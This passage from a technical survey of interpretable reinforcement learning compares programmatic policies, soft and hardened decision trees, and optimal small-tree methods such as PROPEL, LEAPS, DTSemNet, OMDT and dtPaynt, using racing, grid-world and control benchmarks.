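The program completed four unseen tracks that the network did not. The network came closest on Ruudskogen, where it drove 3,232 metres of a 3,274-metre lap. The program also coped better with faulty sensors. When the two sensors that the program relies on were blocked half of the time, the program drove 1,477 metres on Aalborg before crashing, and the network drove 71.

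### Did the program do better because it was a program?

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, offer a simpler explanation for the results on new tracks, which is that the program drove more slowly. A driver trained to go as fast as possible on one track, whether a program or a network, will enter a sharper bend on another track too fast.

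To test this, they changed the reward used to train the network. At each step the reward is

*β* · *V* cos *φ* − |*V* sin *φ*| − *V*|*d*|,

where *V* is the car's speed, *φ* is the angle between the car and the track, and *d* is the distance from the centre line. The first term rewards progress along the track, and the other two penalise leaving its centre. The original experiments used *β* = 1. Rajabpour and colleagues set it to 0.5, which makes speed less attractive, and trained 30 networks on CG-Speedway-1 and 15 on Aalborg. The table compares their lap times with the program's.

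| Track | Program | Cautious network | Cautious networks that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 1:01 | 1:17 | 13 of 30 |
| CG Track 2 | 1:40 | 1:48 | 76% of the 13 |
| E-Road | 1:51 | 1:54 | 69% of the 13 |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 2:24 | 4 of 15 |
| Alpine 2 | 3:16 | 3:13 | all 4 |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | 2:46 | all 4 |

So networks can transfer to these tracks, despite the original crashes. However, the percentages exclude networks that never learned their training track. Only about a third of all 30 networks trained on CG-Speedway-1 could finish on either of the new tracks. The original comparison was also small, covering three trained models.

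The reply also does not establish whether the sketch helped. The program imitated a fast teacher trained with the original reward but drove cautiously, most likely because switched PID controllers could not reproduce the teacher's driving. This caution was useful on other tracks, and nobody had to know that in advance. Rajabpour and colleagues suspect that a program that matched the network's speed would also crash, but they did not test this.

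### PROPEL: a teacher that stays within reach

The slow laps on Aalborg point to another difficulty. If the teacher drives in a way that no program in the sketch can express, more searching won't help. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) reduces this representation gap by changing the teacher. Its method, PROPEL, alternates between two steps.

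In the update step, the policy is the current program plus a small neural correction:

action = program(*s*) + *λ* · network(*s*).

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the network while the program stays fixed. The network's weight in the combined policy, *λ*, is small, so the combined policy can improve on the program but cannot move far from it. In the projection step, a search with DAgger-style data finds a new program that imitates the combined policy, and that program becomes the base for the next correction. NDPS and VIPER each correspond to a single projection from a network trained without regard to what its student can represent.

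The paper also proves a bound. Over *T* rounds, the average cost of the programs exceeds that of the best possible program by at most the order of

*σ* √(1/*T* + *ε*) + *b*,

where *σ* measures the noise in the learning updates, *ε* the imitation error in each projection, and *b* any systematic error in the updates. The imitation errors therefore do not pile up from round to round. But the proof assumes that cost is a convex function of the policy, and this is unlikely to hold in racing, where a slight change in steering can cause a crash.

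Verma, Le and colleagues compared the methods on five TORCS tracks with 25 random seeds each. On the three tracks that most of the networks could finish, PROPEL's programs had median best laps 6 to 13 per cent faster than those of NDPS. On the other two, Ruudskogen and Alpine 2, the networks crashed in 68 and 92 per cent of runs, and programs and trees distilled from them crashed just as often. PROPEL's programs crashed in 16 per cent of runs on each track.

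Part of this gain comes from PROPEL's starting program, a hand-written PID controller that was very slow but never crashed. When PROPEL started from a trained network instead, it crashed on Ruudskogen and Alpine 2 exactly as often as the network did.

The experiment also bears on the dispute about speed. Each driver trained on one of five tracks and was tested on the other four, for 20 combinations in total. PROPEL's programs finished at least half of their runs in 10 combinations, trees trained with PROPEL did so in 5, and the networks did so in 2. The programs were mostly slower than the networks on their training tracks, as Rajabpour and colleagues would expect. But the trees trained on the G-Track circuit lapped it in 78.3 seconds, slightly faster than the networks' 78.8, and could still finish on E-Road, where the networks crashed. Slow driving does not explain the trees' advantage in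 this case, though it is only one pair of tracks.

PROPEL builds a program to replace a neural network. It cannot be used to explain a network that is already in use, because the only network it trains is a correction to its own program.

### Editing a program one piece at a time

A PID sketch suits cars and motors but not every task. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) uses a more general language of numbers, arithmetic and if-then-else, and keeps the search manageable by making small edits. It tries replacing each part of the current program with every valid expression up to four levels deep. The replacement can include the removed part as a single building block, so an edit can also wrap the old expression in a larger one. The search skips invalid combinations, such as adding a number to a true-or-false value. It keeps the edit that makes the program best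 match the teacher, adds data as DAgger does, and repeats the process.

Programs can grow large this way without a deep search. In one test, a single search five levels deep evaluated about as many programs as 20 rounds of search four levels deep. However, the search stops making progress if no single edit improves the fit. In *Learning Differentiable Programs with Admissible Neural Heuristics*, Shah, Zhan and colleagues (2020) judge unfinished programs by temporarily filling their gaps with small neural networks. They tested this on classifying recorded behaviour, not on policies.

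The main task for the local search was to swing a hanging pendulum upright and hold it there. After four rounds of imitating a neural network, the search found a program that could do both:

torque = cos *θ* · cos(exp(sign(*ω* − 1 + exp(2 sin *θ*)))).

Here *θ* is the angle from upright and *ω* is the angular velocity. (The paper lists the sine as the first input and the cosine as the second. They are swapped here because the paper's own hand-written controller makes physical sense only that way.) The sign function returns −1 or 1, which the functions around it convert to about 0.93 or −0.91. Near the top, cos *θ* is close to 1 and exp(2 sin *θ*) − 1 is close to 2*θ*. The program therefore pushes almost as hard as it can in the direction opposite to the sign of *ω* + 2*θ*, which is the cart-pole rule *θ* + *Kω* with *K* = ½. Although the program is only one line long, a reader has to do some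 algebra to see this.

By round 56, the program had grown to 121 symbols. It resembled the network more closely than the round-four program did, but earned only slightly more reward. Stopping at round four therefore makes more sense if the program is meant to replace the network. Continuing is useful for describing the network, though the resulting program is much harder to read.

In another test, the teacher was a short program written in the same language. After ten rounds, the search had found a program that worked well and behaved similarly, but it was not the original. A successful imitation may therefore follow a different rule from its teacher's, even when the teacher's rule is short. The paper attributes the difference to having few observations in some parts of the state space.

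### LEAPS: searching without a teacher

In *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) search directly for programs that earn high return, without a teacher network to imitate. They test this in Karel, a grid world in which an agent moves, turns, and picks up or puts down markers. Karel programs can contain loops, and their conditions use only what the agent senses nearby, such as whether the cell in front is clear.

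LEAPS first generates 50,000 random programs that are unrelated to any task. A neural network learns to compress each program into a list of numbers and to turn the list back into a program. Each list is a point in a continuous space, and training also places programs that behave alike close together, so nearby points usually represent similar behaviour. For example, "repeat twice: move" lands near "move, move".

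For a new task, LEAPS draws random points from this space, turns them into programs, runs the programs, and draws the next points from near those whose programs did best. On six tasks, with a maximum return of 1, it matched or beat every other method except on *Harvester*, where the agent must collect a marker from every cell. LEAPS scored 0.45 there and a neural network 0.90, because the task needs a longer and more complex program than most of the random ones. Loops made the greatest difference on *StairClimber*, where LEAPS scored 1.00 and a VIPER tree, which cannot express "repeat these four moves until you reach the marker", scored 0.02.

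Trivedi and colleagues also asked people to improve some of the weaker programs by hand. Three edits raised the return by 97 per cent on average. The acknowledgements list three participants, so this is a demonstration rather than a user study.

Searching a learned space of programs may be unnecessary. *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* (2024) found that simple hill climbing, which edits the program text and keeps any improvement, significantly outperformed searches in learned spaces on Karel tasks and was less likely to get stuck. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to write the programs. In a grid-based environment, the transformer needed far fewer trials to achieve results competitive with those of a leading search method.

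### The same dispute on a grid

Trivedi and colleagues also took the finished programs from small grids and tested them on grids of 100 by 100 cells. On *StairClimber* and *Maze*, LEAPS programs kept their perfect score, while no neural network scored above 0.04.

Rajabpour and colleagues attribute this to the networks' inputs and complexity. One of the original networks received the whole grid as input, and a larger grid looks very different. Another had the same local view as the programs but used a recurrent memory that was hard to train. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a plain network the local view plus its own last action. The last action matters because an agent on a staircase senses the same surroundings going up as coming down.

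This network averaged 1.00 over 30 seeds on four tasks at both grid sizes. LEAPS matched it on *StairClimber* and *Maze*, but scored 0.45 at both sizes on *FourCorner* and fell from 0.81 on the small grid to 0.21 on the large one on *TopOff*, in which the agent adds markers to existing ones. Both approaches failed on the large grid in *Harvester*. This is stronger evidence than the racing result because the network learned its training tasks reliably and received little more input than the programs did. On these tasks, the restricted input explains the programs' earlier advantage better than their form does.

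In a third environment, a car must leave a tight parking space. Rajabpour and colleagues compared 15 networks with 30 state machines, which are programs that switch between a few fixed manoeuvres, and neither approach was reliable. The networks succeeded in 86 per cent of attempts in training but only 18 per cent when the space was tighter. The state machines' success rate fell from 26 to 16 per cent, though two of them solved all 100 of the tighter cases, which none of the networks did.

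Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to have an advantage on tasks that need data structures such as a queue. Their example is a maze with so few walls that following one does not lead to the exit. A recurrent network scored 0.09 on the training mazes. A program written with the help of a language model solved every test maze, including large ones, by using breadth-first search, which explores all routes outwards from the start. But the program read the full map of walls and the position of the goal, whereas the task as described lets the agent sense only the cells around it. The two sides therefore did not have the same information, a fault that Rajabpour and colleagues also found in the earlier Karel experiments.

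## What do soft decision trees gain, and what is lost when they are made hard?

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts all the weights together to reduce it. An ordinary decision tree cannot learn this way because its loss has jumps, which also put VIPER's trees outside the Q-DAgger guarantee. A soft decision tree removes these jumps by sending every state down both branches, with a probability for each. It can then learn by gradient descent, either from a teacher's actions or directly from reward. To get a tree that people can follow, researchers usually harden it by turning the probabilities back into yes/no answers, but the hardened tree can act differently from the one they trained.

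### From a yes/no test to a probability

Each node of a soft tree computes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The probability of taking the right branch in state *s* is

*p*(*s*) = *σ*(*β*(*w* · *s* + *b*)), where *σ*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*).

Here *w* holds one weight per input, *b* is an offset and *β* sets the steepness. If the sum in the inner brackets is 0.1, a steepness of 1 gives a probability of 0.52, and a steepness of 50 gives 0.99. A steeper sigmoid makes the node behave more like an ordinary oblique test.

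The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the branch probabilities on the way to it, so branches of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. Each leaf stores a fixed probability for every action. The tree can average these action probabilities over all its leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf, or it can use only the most probable leaf. The average changes smoothly with the state, but every node contributes to it, so no single path explains the action. Using only the most probable leaf gives a single path, but the output again jumps when a small change in the state makes a different leaf the most probable.

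Silva and colleagues trace the idea to a 1999 paper by Alberto Suárez and James Lutsko. The version most common in distillation comes from Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton, who in 2017 trained a soft tree to copy an image classifier. Their tree was less accurate than the network, according to *A Survey of Techniques All Classifiers Can Learn from Deep Networks* (2019).

### Training with and without a teacher

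For distillation, let *T*(*a*) be the probability the teacher gives to action *a*, *P*_ℓ(*s*) the probability that state *s* reaches leaf ℓ, and *Q*_ℓ(*a*) the probability stored in that leaf. The usual loss is

loss(*s*) = −Σ_ℓ *P*_ℓ(*s*) Σ_a *T*(*a*) log *Q*_ℓ(*a*).

The inner sum measures how badly one leaf predicts the teacher, and the outer sum averages this over the leaves. Each leaf therefore has to predict the teacher well by itself. For any single state, the loss is lowest when all the probability goes to the best leaf, which pushes the split probabilities towards 0 or 1. A loss that compared the teacher with the averaged output would let two bad leaves cancel each other's errors, and those errors would appear once the tree was hardened.

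Silva and colleagues trained their trees without a teacher, using a policy gradient. The agent picks actions at random according to the tree's averaged probabilities *π*, and the algorithm then changes the tree's parameters by

*η* Σ_t *A*_t ∇ log *π*(*s*_t, *a*_t),

where *η* is a small step size, ∇ denotes the gradient, and *A*_t is the discounted reward collected from step *t* onwards. Actions followed by high reward become more likely.

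The tree has to be soft while it learns because a perfectly hard split has a gradient of zero, so gradient descent cannot adjust its threshold. In a tree with one split, the gradient for the threshold is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of taking one of the two branches. This product is 0.25 when both branches are equally likely and about 0.01 when one has a probability of 99 per cent.

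The leaves can also hold Q-values, but Silva and colleagues advise against this. They analysed a task with four states in a row, where the best threshold is 2.5. The Q-learning update settled at five different thresholds, only one of them correct, while the policy gradient settled only at about 2.465. This one very small example supports their choice of policy gradient but doesn't prove it better in general.

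### How hardening changes an action

Suppose a split sends a state to the left leaf with probability 0.55 and to the right leaf with probability 0.45. The left leaf gives the two actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the right leaf gives them 0 and 1. The soft tree averages the leaves, weighted by the split probabilities, so the first action gets 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33 and the second gets 0.55 × 0.4 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.67. The hardened tree goes left, because 0.55 is more than half, and takes the first action, even though the soft tree gives the second a higher probability.

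Using the most probable leaf from the start would avoid this reversal, but hardening can still change a deeper tree's output. If the root gives the left branch a probability of 0.6 and the next split there is even, each left-hand leaf gets 0.3. If nearly all of the remaining 0.4 goes to one right-hand leaf, that leaf is the most probable, but the hardened tree sends the input left at the root and never reaches it.

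Silva and colleagues go further and convert each oblique test into an axis-aligned one. They keep only the input with the largest weight, rescale the threshold to match, and reduce each leaf to its most probable action. With an angle of 0.02 and an angular velocity of −0.2, the earlier cart-pole rule *θ* + ½*ω* > 0 pushes the cart left, because the sum is −0.08. Dropping the smaller weight leaves *θ* > 0, which pushes the cart right in the same state.

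The table gives their average scores before and after hardening. In lunar lander, the agent must land a spacecraft gently. In the wildfire task, two drones follow two spreading fires and lose points for their distance from the fires. In the *StarCraft II* task, three units hunt for enemies.

| Task | Leaves in best soft tree | Soft tree | Hardened tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 2 | 500 | 499.5 | 500 |
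| Lunar lander | 32 | 97.9 | −88 | 87.7 |
| Wildfire | 32 | −32.0 | −36.4 | −86.7 |
| *StarCraft II* | 8 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 6.6 |

Hardening barely lowered the score on cart-pole but lowered it by 186 points on lunar lander. The paper calls the lunar lander result a threefold improvement over a tree fitted with CART, which scored −280.9, but both trees perform badly. Silva and colleagues also trained rule lists, in which one branch of every test ends in a leaf. Hardening lowered the score of their best *StarCraft II* list from 11.3 to 0.7.

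The CART trees in this study were a weak comparison. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) fitted soft trees and CART trees of depths 2 to 9 to 148,452 states from a network that played cart-pole perfectly. Trees of both kinds matched the network's performance. The episodes lasted only 200 steps, but on this task soft splits had no clear advantage over CART trained on plenty of data.

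The accuracy lost to hardening can also vary widely between training runs. Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026), in *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees*, used a soft tree with small neural networks in its nodes for classification. On SensIT, a sensor dataset, hardening lowered the tree's average accuracy from 84.2 to 76.4 per cent and raised the standard deviation over ten runs from 0.3 to 10.3 points. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the average didn't change.

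### Can anyone read a split over every input?

In an early attempt to interpret distilled soft trees, Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues (2019) distilled them from a network trained on the Mario AI benchmark, a Super Mario game. They treated the weights in each node as a filter over the input and traced which features led to which action probabilities. They described the results as preliminary steps towards interpreting the policy. Other researchers have since distilled soft trees for energy systems, including heat pumps.

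Coppens later turned from soft trees to ordered lists of rules in *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (2021). The agent in that paper sees the game as a 10-by-10 grid centred on Mario, and each cell holds a number that identifies an object. A rule about one cell translates directly into a statement such as "there is a red coin above Mario". A soft split over the same grid has at least 100 weights, and its output depends on a weighted sum of all the cells. A person can display the weights as a picture to see which regions count most, but this is much less precise than reading a rule.

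The number of weights grows quickly even without image inputs. A full tree with 32 leaves has 31 splits, so with lunar lander's eight inputs it has 248 weights and 31 offsets. A full tree with 64 leaves and 32 inputs has 2,016 weights.

A single weight can also be a misleading measure of an input's influence, because inputs differ in scale. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* concludes from its cart-pole tree that the root decision depends most on the pole's angle. But the angle stays below about 0.21 radians during play, while the angular velocity can be several times larger, so the angle needs a larger weight to have the same influence. When two inputs nearly always rise and fall together, as neighbouring pixels often do, training can also shift weight from one to the other with little effect on the tree's decisions.

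One remedy is to simplify the splits during training. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) trains a soft tree for planning bridge maintenance, with a penalty that makes it easier to simplify later, then converts it into a hard oblique tree and prunes it. The paper also warns that if a network transforms the inputs before they reach the tree, the transformed features need a separate explanation.

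The one-input tests of Silva and colleagues are much easier to read. Their hardened wildfire tree never sends a drone south or east, because the simulated fires always spread from southeast to northwest. A firefighter could see from this that the policy would probably fail if the wind changed. In *StarCraft II*, the hardened tree attacks often and never orders units in conflicting directions. Some tests are unnecessary, including two in the cart-pole tree that lead to the same action either way. But these descriptions are of the hardened trees, and in *StarCraft II* the hardened tree scored about a third less than the soft tree that Silva and colleagues trained.

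### SkillTree: choosing skills instead of movements

A robot arm needs a stream of precise joint movements, and a small tree has too few leaves to store them. *SkillTree* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore has the tree choose among a few skills, each of which controls the arm for ten time steps.

They first cut recordings of robot movements into ten-step segments. An encoder network compresses each segment into a list of numbers and replaces that list with the nearest entry in a table of 8 or 16 learned skills. A second network learns to produce the movements from the chosen skill and the current state. Reinforcement learning then trains a soft tree of depth 6 to pick a skill every ten steps. The tree starts as a copy of another soft tree that has learned from the recordings which skills usually follow which states.

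Wen and colleagues harden the tree by running it for 1,000 episodes, recording the skill it chooses in each state, and fitting a CART tree to those choices, rather than by rounding its splits. This is a second distillation, with the soft tree as the teacher. In one version, they keep only episodes in which the arm completed at least two subtasks (at least one in the office task). The table shows the average number of subtasks completed. The neural method is SPiRL, which has no tree and can blend skills freely, and the last column gives results for a CART tree fitted to SPiRL's choices.

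| Task | SPiRL | Soft tree, 64 leaves | Hard tree, 64 leaves | Hard tree, successful episodes | CART from SPiRL, about 1,000 leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, first set | 3.08 | 2.90 | 3.06 | 3.25 | 2.11 |
| Kitchen, second set | 2.82 | 2.58 | 2.52 | 2.62 | 1.16 |
| CALVIN (drawer, slider and lights) | 2.80 | 1.90 | 2.42 | 3.00 | 1.02 |
| Office cleaning | 1.48 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

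Training a hard tree to imitate the soft one lost almost no performance here. Most of the differences between the soft and hard trees are small compared with the variation in the results, so the improvement on CALVIN may be partly due to chance. Selecting successful episodes also makes the hard tree copy the soft tree's better performances, which is useful if the hard tree is meant to replace the soft tree but less useful if it is meant to explain it.

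The soft tree may not have been necessary. The 1,000-leaf trees had to imitate a teacher with continuous skills, while the 64-leaf trees only had to choose from a short list. Wen and colleagues also trained a neural policy that used the short list, and it completed 2.97 subtasks on the first kitchen set. The comparison does not include a CART tree fitted to that policy, which would have separated the benefit of the soft tree from the benefit of the list.

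On the first kitchen set, a hard tree with only seven tests still completed 3.03 subtasks on average. Each test compares one position of the arm or an object with a threshold, so a person can easily see when the robot changes skill. To find out what each skill does, Wen and colleagues ran it alone and recorded which subtasks it completed. A neural network still produces the movements, and the tree does not explain them.

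### Training a hard tree from the start

Panda and colleagues avoid hardening with DTSemNet, a neural network that always chooses the same leaf as a hard oblique tree. Each test *i* computes a weighted sum *I*_i, and the tree goes right if the sum is positive. The network splits this sum into two signals, max(0, *I*_i) and max(0, −*I*_i), only one of which is above zero. Each leaf then adds up all the signals in the tree except those that would send a state away from that leaf.

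Suppose the root's sum is 0.3 and the right-hand branch leads to a second test, whose sum is −2. The tree goes right and then left. The leaf it reaches scores 2.3, the total of both magnitudes. The score of the leaf to the left of the root leaves out the root's 0.3, so it is 2. The score of the leaf on the far right leaves out the second test's 2, so it is 0.3. The correct leaf always has the highest score because only its score includes the magnitude of every test. The scores change gradually with the weights, so gradient descent works without a sigmoid in the splits. Each action takes the score of its best leaf, so the highest-scoring action is exactly the tree's action.

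Earlier methods for training hard trees computed the output with yes/no tests but treated the tests as smooth when computing the gradient. Because of this approximation, called the straight-through estimator, the training updates don't exactly match the hard tree that chooses the actions. The table compares DTSemNet with DGT, an oblique tree trained with the straight-through estimator, and with VIPER trees of the same depth. The scores are averages over five trained policies.

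| Task | Depth | DTSemNet | Network | DGT | VIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 499.95 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | 4 | −82.5 | −84 | −83.1 | −83.9 |
| Lunar lander | 5 | 252.5 | 245 | 183.6 | 86.7 |
| *StarCraft II* | 6 | 15.5 | 10.5 | 8.2 | 10.6 |

On lunar lander, where hardening had ruined the trees of Silva and colleagues, a hard DTSemNet tree with 32 leaves did as well as the network. VIPER needed more than 1,300 leaves for comparable performance. But each DTSemNet test uses all the inputs, while a VIPER test uses only one, so trees of equal depth are not equally easy to read. Panda and colleagues gave the networks about as many learned parameters as the trees, so a reader would have about as many numbers to check in either. The tree's advantage is that any one decision on lunar lander involves only five tests.

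For continuous actions, DTSemNet puts a linear formula in each leaf, as ORCAID does. Training first blends the formulas of the four highest-scoring leaves, then reduces the number to one and refits the formulas with the tests frozen. Panda and colleagues call this approximation-free because the gradient matches the function in use at every stage. But the blended policy differs from the final tree, so the procedure resembles gradual hardening followed by a correction. On the two-legged walker, the tree scored 325, while the network and a version of DTSemNet that used the straight-through estimator each scored 315.

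These trees learned from reward instead of copying a network, as do those in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024). DTSemNet could also serve as a student, since predicting a teacher's action is a classification problem and Panda and colleagues already train it on classification data. The designer would still have to choose the tree's depth in advance, and Panda and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for images because a tree would need too many leaves.

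## Is it better to train a small tree directly than to copy a network?

DTSemNet trains its trees on reward instead of having them imitate a teacher. This can be an advantage when the tree has to be small. Like the racing programs, a small tree may be unable to represent a good teacher's policy. If this representation gap is wide, the best small tree may use an entirely different strategy, and training it to imitate the teacher is unlikely to produce that strategy.

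### Two routes and one leaf

Suppose an agent can move up, down or right, and two routes lead to a reward. One gives a reward of 10 but runs down a staircase, so the agent must alternate between "right" and "down". The other gives a reward of 8 and needs only "up". A step off either route ends the episode with no reward. A well-trained teacher takes the staircase and gets 10.

If the student is restricted to a tree with a single leaf, it must take the same action in every state. About half of the teacher's labels are "right" and the other half "down", so the copy picks one of these, steps off the staircase within two moves and earns 0. DAgger doesn't help, because the teacher also labels the states the student visits "right" or "down", so "up" never appears in the data. VIPER's weights don't help either, since they change how often a state appears but not its label. An algorithm that compares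 returns would try all three actions, keep "up" and earn 8.

Copying aims to minimize disagreement with the teacher, while direct training aims to maximize return. If some tree of the allowed size matches the teacher exactly, a perfect solution to either problem earns at least as much return as the teacher. Otherwise, the tree that best matches the teacher can earn much less than the tree with the highest return. DAgger's guarantee doesn't rule out this gap. Even the best single-leaf tree disagrees with the teacher about half of the time, so the bound permits a student that earns no return.

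The leaf that scores 8 disagrees with the teacher in every state the teacher visits. We can't use it to explain why the teacher goes right, though it can replace the teacher with a modest loss of reward.

*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) gives a less extreme example. A robot must leave a maze in which each move has a 10 per cent chance of taking it to the wrong neighbouring cell. The optimal policy takes 12.8 steps on average, and a tree needs a depth of at least 4 to express it. The best tree of depth 2 avoids a staircase-shaped corner of the maze and takes 13.3 steps. It is half a step slower, but a reader has at most three tests to understand instead of as many as 15.

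### Finding the best tree with an integer program

*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) presents OMDT, a method that searches for the best tree of a given size. OMDT needs a full description of the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), with all its states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, whereas VIPER needs only a simulator to run the agent in.

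The method's central quantity is *x*(*s*, *a*), the expected number of times the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, with later visits discounted. If *r*(*s*, *a*) is the expected immediate reward, the expected return is

Σ_s Σ_a *x*(*s*, *a*) *r*(*s*, *a*).

OMDT maximises this sum, but the frequencies must be ones that an agent could actually produce. For every state *s*, they must satisfy

Σ_a *x*(*s*, *a*) = *p*₀(*s*) + *γ* Σ_s′ Σ_a′ *P*(*s′*, *a′*, *s*) *x*(*s′*, *a′*),

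where *p*₀(*s*) is the probability of starting in *s*. In words, the agent leaves a state as often as it starts there or arrives from elsewhere. These two formulas alone describe a standard way to compute the best policy of any size.

OMDT adds constraints that force the policy to be a tree. Each node must choose exactly one input and one threshold, and each leaf exactly one action. The tests then determine which leaf every state reaches. Let *π*(*s*, *a*) be 1 if that leaf holds action *a*, and 0 otherwise. A final constraint connects the tree to the frequencies:

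*x*(*s*, *a*) ≤ *π*(*s*, *a*) / (1 − *γ*).

When *π*(*s*, *a*) is 0, the agent can never take *a* in *s*. When it is 1, the constraint has no effect, because discounted visits cannot add up to more than 1 + *γ* + *γ*² + … = 1/(1 − *γ*). In the example with two routes, a leaf that holds "up" sets the frequencies of "right" and "down" to zero in every state, and the expected return is 8 without discounting.

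The result is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear formulas in which some variables must be whole numbers. Standard solvers keep track of the best tree found so far and an upper limit on the reward any tree of that size could achieve. When the best tree's reward reaches that limit, the solver has proved that no tree of that size is better.

### What the comparison with VIPER measured

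Vos and Verwer compared OMDT with VIPER in 13 small environments, using trees with at most seven tests. VIPER's teacher was an exactly optimal policy, so where VIPER did worse, a poor teacher was not the cause. The table shows some of the results, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy of any size scores 1.

| Environment | States | VIPER | OMDT, 5 minutes | OMDT, 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
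| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiger and antelope | 626 | −0.10 | −0.17 | 0.52 |
| 3D navigation | 125 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | 2,424 | 0.80 | −0.06 | 0.43 |

In 8 of the 13 environments, trees with seven tests came close to the unrestricted optimum. The paper reports 11 wins for OMDT over VIPER after two hours, but three of these are ties at 1.00.

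The representation gap is clearest in the 12 × 12 frozen lake, where the agent must cross slippery ice without falling into a hole. The optimal policy often passes through the right-hand part of the lake, and VIPER's tree uses leaves on that part even though an agent following the tree never goes there. The tree then has too few leaves to avoid the holes on the left. OMDT instead uses its leaves on the parts of the lake that its own agent visits.

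XOR poses a different problem, because the tests its tree needs are useful only in combination and CART's greedy search fails to find them. OMDT's perfect score proves that a tree of this size can play optimally, so the size limit need not lower return. A better tree-fitting algorithm might copy the teacher successfully. Part of OMDT's lead over VIPER therefore comes from exhaustive search rather than from optimising return directly.

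Exhaustive search also limits OMDT. In the worst case, its running time grows exponentially with the size of the optimization problem it solves, which for tic-tac-toe has 61,239 variables and 218,175 constraints. On that game, VIPER took 21 seconds to produce a tree that performed much better than the one OMDT had found after two hours. OMDT proved its tree optimal in seven environments, the largest of which had 533 states.

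### Reaching larger models

dtPaynt, a tool by Andriushchenko and colleagues, first computes the best policy without a size limit. It then uses a logic solver to check whether any tree of the chosen depth can express that policy. If not, the solver returns a few states whose actions no such tree can reproduce together, and dtPaynt uses them to divide the possible trees into two groups. For each group, it computes the best policy that uses only actions available to at least one tree in the group. No tree in the group can exceed this policy's value, so dtPaynt can discard the group if it has already found a tree that is at least as good.

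In the example with two routes, the best policy alternates between "right" and "down", which a tree with one leaf cannot do. dtPaynt might then split the possible leaves into two groups, one with "right" and the other with "down" and "up". The best policy in the second group always goes up, which one leaf can express, so dtPaynt has found a tree worth 8. The first group is worth 0, so the search ends.

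With 20 minutes per problem, dtPaynt and OMDT did about equally well on ten smaller models. On 11 larger ones, with up to 10,000 states, OMDT was never ahead at any depth, and dtPaynt usually led by a wide margin. dtPaynt also handled models with about a million states when a very small tree was good enough. In one, a single leaf was optimal, partly because dtPaynt lets the agent act at random wherever the leaf's action is unavailable. Success on these very large models depends more on how simple a good policy can be than on the number of states.

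Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *SPOT*, improve a tree in rounds. Each round computes the Q-values of the current tree and looks for the new tree with the highest value of

Σ_s Φ(*s*) *Q*(*s*, tree(*s*)),

where Φ(*s*) is a weight for each state. Once the Q-values are fixed, each state contributes to the sum separately. The search then has to branch only over the tree's tests and leaves, and it can divide the work among processors. On one model with 4,093 states, a round took 16 seconds on ten processor cores, against 11,528 seconds with a standard solver.

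SPOT computes Q-values as if the current tree acts from the next step on, rather than the teacher as in VIPER. An action therefore gets no credit for opening a route that the tree cannot follow. If the current leaf holds "up", going right at the start is worth 0, not 10. But SPOT can get stuck. If the current leaf holds "right", going up at the start is also worth 0, because the tree would step off the route on its next move.

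The proof that SPOT converges to the best policy assumes that a tree of the allowed size can express an optimal policy, so it does not cover cases with a representation gap. In the experiments, Xiong and colleagues gave every state the same weight, so a tree could again use leaves on states its policy never reaches.

They tested SPOT on nine models with 256 to 7,958 states. With trees of depth 3 and an hour for each method, SPOT beat OMDT on five models and lost on four. It did much better on some models when it started from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes. On the 4,093-state model, this raised the normalised return from OMDT's 0.05 to 0.64. The paper also reports a 506 per cent gain on a network-protocol model, but the return rose only from 0.0005 to 0.003, and both trees were barely better than random.

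### Paying to ask questions

Most reinforcement learning tasks come with a simulator rather than a complete table of probabilities. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) turns the choice of a tree into a task that an ordinary learning algorithm can attempt. The method hides the state from the agent and gives the agent a small penalty for each query about it.

In cart-pole, every input is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the agent starts with only those bounds for each input. It can test whether the pole's angle is above 0.5. If it isn't, the upper bound for the angle falls to 0.5. The agent can then run another test or push the cart. After a push, all the bounds return to 0 and 1, and the process repeats.

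A neural network can learn this task, but it chooses every question and push from the bounds alone, so it can be converted into a decision tree with exactly the same behaviour. To extract the tree, the researcher gives the network the widest bounds and records its choice. If the choice is a question, it becomes a node, and the researcher repeats the process with the bounds that follow from each answer. If the choice is a push of the cart, it becomes a leaf. The penalty for asking questions discourages unnecessary ones.

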